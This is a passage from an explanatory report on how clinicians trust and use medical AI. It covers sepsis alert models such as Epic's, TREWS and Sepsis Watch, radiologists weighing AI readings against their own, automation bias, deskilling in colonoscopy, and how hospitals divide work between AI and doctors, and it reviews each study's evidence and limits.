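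Epic also paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting predictive algorithms and making other upgrades, according to a STAT News investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments were part of an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model or one of their own. It also cited falls in sepsis deaths of 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after they adopted its model, though those figures alone can't show how many patients would have died without it.

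A hospital can test a model by having it calculate scores without showing alerts, then comparing the scores with what later happened to the patients. This requires data specialists, whom many hospitals do not employ.

Results from other hospitals are a poor substitute for local testing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external tests of the first Epic model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A comparison of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The alerts may therefore work least well in hospitals with many very sick patients, which might seem to need them most.

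A sepsis alert also needs to be tested more than once. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, as Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The virus produced many of the same signs as sepsis, and nurses who knew in January how much attention an alert deserved would have had to relearn it in April.

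### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and learns from each hospital's past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

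| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case arising within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The revised model beat the original at all four health systems, where the original's AUC ran from 0.65 to 0.84. It also held up much better, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test for sepsis. Among the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician acted, depending on the health system.

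Most alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. At Michigan, 13% of alerts were right, about the same as in the 2021 study, although the revised model caught nearly twice the share of cases. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. But a Michigan nurse could reasonably have concluded from experience that the new alerts were no more believable than the old ones.

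The results also depend on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. Counting patients gives the model credit if any score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold, even one from several days earlier. Counting every score comes closer to testing what a nurse needs to know, which is whether a patient is about to get worse. When Wong and colleagues counted scores and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

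Other design choices make the model look more accurate. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour, until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. This excluded 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Some alerts may therefore have counted as correct partly because doctors responded to them, though the overall sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals switched models. The researchers did not measure whether patients did better.

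### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Developers trained TREWS on five years of records from three hospitals. After hearing from clinicians, they delayed each alert until the patient showed some sign of organ trouble. This shortened the warning time, but it meant that a doctor who went to the bedside would find something to confirm.

A doctor who receives an alert opens a page in the patient's record and enters an evaluation. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) examined two years of TREWS use at five hospitals, covering 469,419 patient visits. Doctors or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts. For most comparable systems at hospitals without dedicated staff to handle alerts, the reported share is between 6% and 45%.

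Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated and rejected or left open the rest. This is a better sign than near-universal agreement would have been, because TREWS also produced false alarms.

Adams and colleagues (2022) then studied deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert had come before they received antibiotics, out of 590,736 patients the system monitored (*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 2026). When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (nearly a fifth in relative terms) than when nobody did, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

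TREWS sent alerts for every patient in the comparison, and clinicians' behaviour, rather than random assignment, determined which group each patient was in. Henry and colleagues had found that clinicians more often dismissed alerts for sepsis patients with complicated cases or unusual symptoms, and such patients may be more likely to die however quickly clinicians respond.

Suppose 10% of patients with typical symptoms die, 20% of patients with unusual symptoms die, and prompt confirmation doesn't change either rate. If 80% of the promptly confirmed group have typical symptoms, 12% of that group will die. If only half of the other group have typical symptoms, 15% of that group will die. The three-point gap comes entirely from which patients the doctors recognised quickly.

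The researchers could adjust for such differences only as far as the records captured them. A quiet shift or an attentive doctor could also lead to both a quick response and better care. If clinicians hurried to the patients who looked closest to death, however, the study could understate the benefit of responding quickly. The study is reasonable evidence that acting quickly on these alerts is associated with better outcomes, but weaker evidence that installing TREWS saves lives.

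### What clinicians said about TREWS

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, where the system had been running for at least six months. None fully understood the machine learning behind it. Some thought it simply checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. They did not think a better understanding would change their decisions about a patient.

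The clinicians had learned what to expect from the system by watching it with different kinds of patients. National Weather Service forecasters wanted to learn about new models the same way. But doctors can't tell as reliably as forecasters whether an alert was right, because treatment may prevent the decline it predicted.

Many clinicians had also started using TREWS because a colleague or head of department recommended it, or because they had seen how the developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the doctor's own. Local validation supplies that kind of evidence. A recommendation from a department head who has not seen such evidence is a much weaker reason to trust the system, though it may be just as persuasive.

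The clinicians also felt that the decision remained theirs. They called the system a "second pair of eyes" and said they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it. This autonomy probably makes people more willing to use a system, as in the experiments where participants could adjust a forecast, but it doesn't help them judge when to defer to it. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested trial results, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

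Some clinicians worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients themselves, and one said they had already seen this happen. Others feared that regulators would use such systems to force doctors to give treatment they thought was wrong.

All of them preferred TREWS to the old alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for a blood test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. Some of their enthusiasm may therefore have been relief at no longer using the old alert. The hospital was also a favourable setting, since staff could question the developers and have them adjust the alerts' sensitivity.

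### The nurses who telephoned

At Duke University Hospital, nurses review a model's sepsis warnings before passing them to doctors. Every hour, Sepsis Watch uses a neural network trained on 42,000 hospital stays to estimate each emergency patient's chance of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, working elsewhere in the building, see the results as coloured cards on a tablet. When a card turns red for high risk or black for probable sepsis, a nurse reads the patient's record and telephones the emergency doctor in charge. If the doctor agrees, the nurse checks that the patient gets each step of the treatment.

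*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020) reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses thought the model was accurate and better than the scoring system they had used before. The doctors were less convinced, having seen the model miss patients who went on to intensive care and flag others whose problem was chronic lung disease.

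An emergency doctor at Duke had noticed that an order for blood cultures reliably brought a call about an hour later, and inferred that the model gave cultures too much weight. Whether or not that was the cause, the doctor already suspected sepsis before the call came. Michigan's researchers needed thousands of records to find a similar fault in Epic's model.

Making the calls took skill. At first, doctors asked the nurses who they were and whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. Nurses learned to open with something from the patient's record, to show they had done more than read out a score. Some waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call, which made the calls more convincing but used up some of the model's lead time. One nurse said it would be hard to press a doctor to start antibiotics if the two had never met.

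The two groups also had different evidence. The project team gave the nurses data on how well the programme was working. Several doctors asked for similar feedback, including on cases they had missed and the model had caught. Without it, a doctor remembers the pointless interruptions but can't tell how many alerts were useful. With only 15 interviews, four of them with people who had helped design the programme, the study can't show how common either view was.

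Nurses also filtered alerts from another model, COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that they passed about 55% on to doctors, and that the patients in those alerts were more likely to get antibiotics on time. The nurses' judgement may have helped, or they may have picked out the patients whose sepsis was easiest to see.

### An accurate alert that few doctors found useful

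The University of Pennsylvania's health system had its own machine learning alert, which performed very well in validation. Alerts were 13 times as common among patients who developed severe sepsis as among those who did not. For Epic's first model at Michigan, the equivalent ratio for sepsis was about 2 (33% divided by 17%).

Researchers surveyed the clinicians responsible for the patient within six hours of each of 247 alerts. Thirteen percent of doctors and other prescribers found the alert helpful, compared with 40% of nurses. Six percent of prescribers said it had changed what they did, against 28% of nurses. Two thirds of prescribers already thought the patient had sepsis when the alert arrived, compared with 38% of nurses.

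By 48 hours, the share of prescribers who found the alert helpful had risen to 33%, perhaps because the patients' later course had shown that the alert was right. But only 30 prescribers answered that second survey, and those with an opinion about the alert may have been more likely to reply.

Later interviews at Penn, published as *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), show how people come to dismiss alerts by habit. One clinician had lost count of how often they had clicked "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen. A nurse had found an earlier alert useful for spotting slight trends, but believed the hospital had dropped it because it went off too often.

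In England, where hospitals have built sepsis screening tools into their electronic records, *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* combined 22 interviews with 12 periods of observation in three hospital groups. Staff there also said the alert supported but could never replace their judgement. They found it less useful as they gained experience, and in units with more senior staff for each patient. Junior staff valued having a firm reason to call for help, but a senior emergency doctor responsible for 60 patients also valued the alerts, because nobody can watch that many people at once.

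Some staff do not know all the features of their hospital's sepsis alert. In a survey of 92 trainee doctors, 80 knew their hospital had one. Of those 80, only nine had ever used the treatment guide linked to it, and 36 did not know they could suppress the alert (*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 2026).

### Randomised trials

Most studies of these systems measure only their accuracy. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, measured what happened in real care.

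*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For some patients, the record displayed a warning flag and the system also notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so either could have made the difference.

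In the other study, at a hospital in Thailand, 68.4% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% with usual care (p = 0.04). The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The model had an AUC of 0.93, but even a very accurate model can save little time where doctors are already this fast.

These trials are better evidence than the TREWS comparison that alerts can speed up treatment. But their results cover only patients who had sepsis, so they do not show how many people without it received antibiotics because of a false alarm. The reported reductions in deaths come from the non-randomised studies.

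### Why the reception differed

Accuracy probably explains part of the difference in trust. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, while Epic's first model caught 33% at Michigan. If each patient set off at most one alert, about a quarter of TREWS alerts were for patients whom researchers later identified as having sepsis, roughly double Epic's share. The studies used different definitions of sepsis, but the gap is large. Accuracy wasn't enough at Penn, where most doctors found the alert unhelpful even though it had done well in validation.

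TREWS also produced fewer alerts, about seven for every 100 visits, while Epic's model flagged 18 of every 100 patients at Michigan, some of them repeatedly. Fewer alerts leave clinicians more time to look at each one. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence further alerts for several hours after the first, which provides part of this benefit but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

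Clinicians answered TREWS so often partly because the system gave them a page for recording a decision. Duke had a more elaborate workflow, in which a trained nurse checked every high-risk case, but its doctors still complained. Phone calls are harder to ignore than on-screen messages, which also makes them more annoying when they contain no new information.

Local development doesn't distinguish the successful alerts from the failures either, since Penn and Duke both developed theirs locally. Training on a hospital's own patients seems to make a model more accurate there, but may not make it more accurate elsewhere. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to use an earlier Hopkins score in the Netherlands and had trouble matching the patients, the measurements and the definition of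 the outcome.

Part of the contrast may come from who evaluated the systems and what they measured. Outsiders who tested Epic's first model got worse results than the company had. The team that built TREWS ran the studies of it, and two team members and the university stand to earn money from the system through a company called Bayesian Health. Insiders can publish disappointing results, as those at Penn did. The Michigan team studied records, while the Hopkins and Duke teams also asked clinicians what they thought, but nobody asked the users of all three systems the same questions.

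The evidence best fits a simpler account, in which clinicians value an alert when it gives them new information that they can check. That would explain why nurses liked Sepsis Watch and the Penn alert more than doctors did, although each system used the same model for both groups. A nurse watching a whole department from another floor learns a lot from a red card, but a doctor who has just ordered a blood culture learns almost nothing and can reasonably find the alert useless, even when it is right. This account would also explain the appeal of TREWS, whose alerts came with a sign that a doctor could verify at the bedside.

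The four health systems in the 2026 study could test part of this. They replaced Epic's first model with the second and changed nothing else about how alerts reached staff. Wong and colleagues reported both models' accuracy, but not how people responded to them. If the health systems logged those responses, they could check whether nurses and doctors acted on more of the true alerts after the switch, and how many months it took them to notice that the model had improved.

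## Doctors combining an AI's reading of an image with their own

A nurse can learn something new from a sepsis alert, but an AI that reads X-rays usually analyzes the same image the doctor sees, so the doctor has to judge how much the AI's reading adds. Many doctors now face this problem. According to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that US regulators had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images.

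Images also suit experiments, because researchers can reuse old cases with an agreed answer. Some of these experiments have found that doctors rely too little on AI, and others have found that they rely on it too much.

### An accurate model that did not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave the probability of conditions such as airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood.

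The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave their own probability for each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists for their probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could be wrong.

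Participants had good reason to take the AI seriously. Before they started, they read about its past performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. A gap of 20 percentage points, for example, would shrink to about 16. People in laboratory experiments on advice usually move further toward the advice, although the measures are not quite the same.

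On average, the radiologists were no more accurate with the AI than without it, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions could also have helped them, because a statistical formula that combined those predictions with the radiologists' readings did better than either alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

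The average includes both gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted a very low probability of a condition, but less accurate when it predicted an intermediate one. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The rule that best fitted their behaviour was:

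log odds with the AI = 0.88 × log odds from own reading + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

Odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the odds it gives divided by the odds for patients in general. If the two readings were independent, both weights should be 1.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 30%, and the AI puts it at 2%. If the AI's estimate reflects entirely new information, the correct combined estimate is about 3%. Under the fitted rule, the radiologist answers 20%, which ignores most of the AI's information.

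In another patient, the radiologist notices a faint shadow, recognises it as harmless and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The same shadow leads the AI to estimate 40%. That is above the 20% for patients in general, so the radiologist takes it as a sign of disease and raises the estimate to 16%. But the radiologist had already considered the shadow, so the estimate should have stayed at about 10%.

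The second kind of mistake was common. Agarwal and colleagues took radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI and estimated how much its prediction added to each radiologist's own reading.

| What the AI's prediction added | Share of readings | Change in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| At least as much as it appeared to | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Less than it appeared to, but in the right direction | 52.4% | +3.2 |
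| Evidence in the opposite direction from how it appeared | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by how often they occurred, these changes add up to almost exactly zero.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. The two-mistake explanation is less certain than the finding that the AI did not help, because the researchers had not specified the model of belief before the experiment. But radiologists who only gave the AI too little weight would still have gained something from every kind of prediction, so a second mistake is needed to explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

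*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people also gave too little weight to an AI that was often more accurate than they were. In both datasets, people seemed to give the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

The radiologists also differed from one another, and 48% of them did better with the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and found that, among those who were equally accurate, the ones with a better idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This makes sense, because radiologists who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to rely on the AI. Hospitals could tell radiologists how often they have been right, but the experiment did not test whether that would help.

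### Errors planted in the advice

Other researchers have found radiologists following an AI much too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI, but the researchers had chosen it themselves.

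The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
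| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that put a mammogram in too high a category, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

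These figures don't show how many errors the suggestions caused, because the radiologists didn't first rate the images without them, and some of the 12 images may have been harder than others. The experiment measures how vulnerable radiologists are to a wrong suggestion, but the harm in a clinic also depends on how often suggestions are wrong, and here they were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. A reader who is right 80% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one will be right 62% of the time overall if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but 79% if only 2% are.

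In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. They read each scan twice, once with an AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times.

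Disease that the AI misses may be harder to guard against than a false mark, because a mark at least gives the doctor something to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the typical reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly indicated that there was none. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so some readers had hardly looked at them rather than weighing the evidence and siding with the AI.

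### Explanations did not expose a bad model

Doctors who can see what an AI based its answer on might notice when the reason is a bad one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

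The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One treated low bone density in patients over 80 as a sign of disease, although bone density has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so a clinician could see that the model was using irrelevant ones.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With a biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the decline. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* stresses that clinicians' accuracy did not recover even though the areas highlighted in the explanations revealed the bias.

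Part of the problem is that a highlighted image shows which areas influenced a model's prediction but not how the model interpreted them. A bright patch over the lower lung could reflect pneumonia, heart failure or a rib that the model misread. To catch the bias, a clinician would have to know that bone is irrelevant, notice that it was highlighted, and be willing to discard the prediction. Most participants were not radiologists, who might have done better.

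Explanations added little for specialists in at least one other experiment. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The difference between the last two figures was too small to distinguish from chance. This experiment tested whether explanations made helpful advice more helpful, whereas Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they worked as a safeguard against bad advice.

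Dratsch suggested other protections, such as showing doctors how confident the AI is and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. But the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probability every time, and its uncertain predictions still made them less accurate. They would probably have needed to learn how much a middling probability adds to what they have already seen in the image.

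### How a radiologist can rely too little and too much

One habit can produce both underuse and overuse of an AI, even though the two results seem to conflict. Suppose a radiologist always moves their estimate 30% of the way towards the AI's. For a patient who has pneumonia, the radiologist starts at a 50% probability of pneumonia, the AI estimates 90%, and the radiologist ends at 62%, still quite unsure because they relied on the AI too little. For a patient without pneumonia, the radiologist starts at 10%, the AI wrongly estimates 90%, and the radiologist ends at 34%. Here they relied on the AI too much, and 34% may be enough for them to order a needless scan.

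Advising this radiologist to trust the AI more would help the patient with pneumonia but harm the one without it, and a warning about automation bias would do the reverse. The radiologist needs some way to distinguish the two cases, such as knowing that this AI often mistakes old scars for pneumonia.

The experiments also encouraged different behaviour. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a single category to accept or reject, straight after the AI had made ten correct suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues gave them a probability and let them move a slider by any amount. A radiologist who has no strong preference between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories may reasonably let the AI decide, and will then repeat the AI's mistakes.

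### In working hospitals

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often contradicted a radiologist's first judgement without explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

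Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgement. They had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they could see in the image. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results did not become part of their decisions. A hospital that counted all three departments as AI users would have missed this difference. However, the researchers did not show that the department that used the results made better diagnoses, and questioning each result takes time that a busy department may not have.

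In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used records from another hospital system to track how nearly 400 radiologists' reliance on AI changed over two years. The records covered more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags at first but only 12% by the second year.

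The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Agreement rates alone can't show which. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

Radiologists sometimes diagnosed a clot when the AI had reported none. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days of such a diagnosis, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have dissolved other clots in the meantime, and doctors do not choose patients for repeat scans at random.

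### Detection after the AI is switched off

A doctor who relies on an AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box on the screen around possible adenomas.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off at random by day. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

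The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points was unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less focused and less motivated when they have to search alone.

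But the clinics were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, and the clinics gave the free appointments to patients on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

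The results for colonoscopies with AI make lost skill alone a less convincing explanation. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when they used it, which was also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection on days with and without AI. A comparison with clinics that had not introduced AI, over the same months, would have helped separate these causes, but the study included none.

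If the effect is real, the trials that made AI look useful may have exaggerated its benefit. They compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it, and those without it may search less well because they use AI on other days.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in doctors' ability to find polyps without AI after they had worked with it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

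| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors clearly benefited from the AI, and neither group was clearly better or worse after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect may therefore be a temporary habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not simply between two separate groups of researchers.

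The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill, though. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors began the last phase an average of about a year and a half after the first, and improvement from ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

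Evidence on trainees is even more limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in their later work, but the study compared only six doctors.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They see no harm in this as long as doctors can still cope when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials. Measuring performance without the AI is worthwhile whichever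 side is right, because a clinic can't otherwise tell whether its doctors would notice a fault in the system.

### Who reads which image, and when

Most of these doctors received advice on every case, but a hospital can also use the AI to select which images a doctor reads. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate how best to divide the work of checking for airspace opacity. They compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI, accounting for the harm from missed disease and the cost of radiologists' time.

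Under the best plan, radiologists rarely saw the AI's prediction. The AI alone handled the X-rays on which it was confident, and radiologists read most of the others without its help. Even if missing a case were extremely harmful, radiologists would read only 51% of the X-rays. If they correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, they would use the prediction much more often under the best plan.

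*Reimagining AI in Radiology* (Applied Radiology, 2025) reports a similar proposal from Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the radiology experiment. They want AI and radiologists to have separate roles because they think constantly reading images together leaves doctors torn between distrusting the AI and depending on it.

Separate roles would prevent radiologists from misusing the AI's advice, but would also remove the person who might catch mistakes it makes with high confidence. A hospital could limit this risk by sending a random sample of the AI's cases to radiologists, who would read them without knowing its answer. Agarwal and colleagues also considered only one condition at a time in their calculation, while a chest X-ray may show several. Radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the easy cases may start to expect disease in every image they read.

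A large Swedish trial tested a more cautious division of work in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The AI sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, without more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut reading work by 44%.

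Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial shows that this combination of sorting and marking can improve detection even if individual radiologists weigh the advice imperfectly, but not how much of the gain came from each part. Radiologists who see a high risk score may look more carefully, and the marks may direct them to something they would have missed.

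Hospitals can also have doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. Another 33 read the same X-rays with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. The harm from uncertain predictions appeared in the two groups' combined results, so recording a first answer does not guarantee that a doctor will weigh the AI's answer correctly.

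Reading an image before seeing the AI's result should help doctors more with disease that the AI misses, because they search the whole image without knowing that the AI found nothing. It also keeps them in practice and gives the hospital a first answer to compare with the final one.

We would learn more if studies also recorded why doctors change their readings. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then rated them again. When they changed a category, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee can check an overlooked mass on the image, but one who feels surer only because the AI agrees has learned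 little if both misread the same shadow.

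## General-purpose AI advisers, starting with doctors who use language models

An AI that reads mammograms does one job, so a radiologist who works with it for years can learn where it tends to go wrong. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, answers almost any question in fluent prose, so a doctor may ask it about a rash and then about a drug interaction. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 39% of doctors who used AI had it summarise research or standards of care, 30% used it for treatment plans and 17% for help with diagnosis, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Most trials of language models in medicine concern diagnosis, because researchers can usually score it against a right answer.

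### Doctors who scored lower than their adviser

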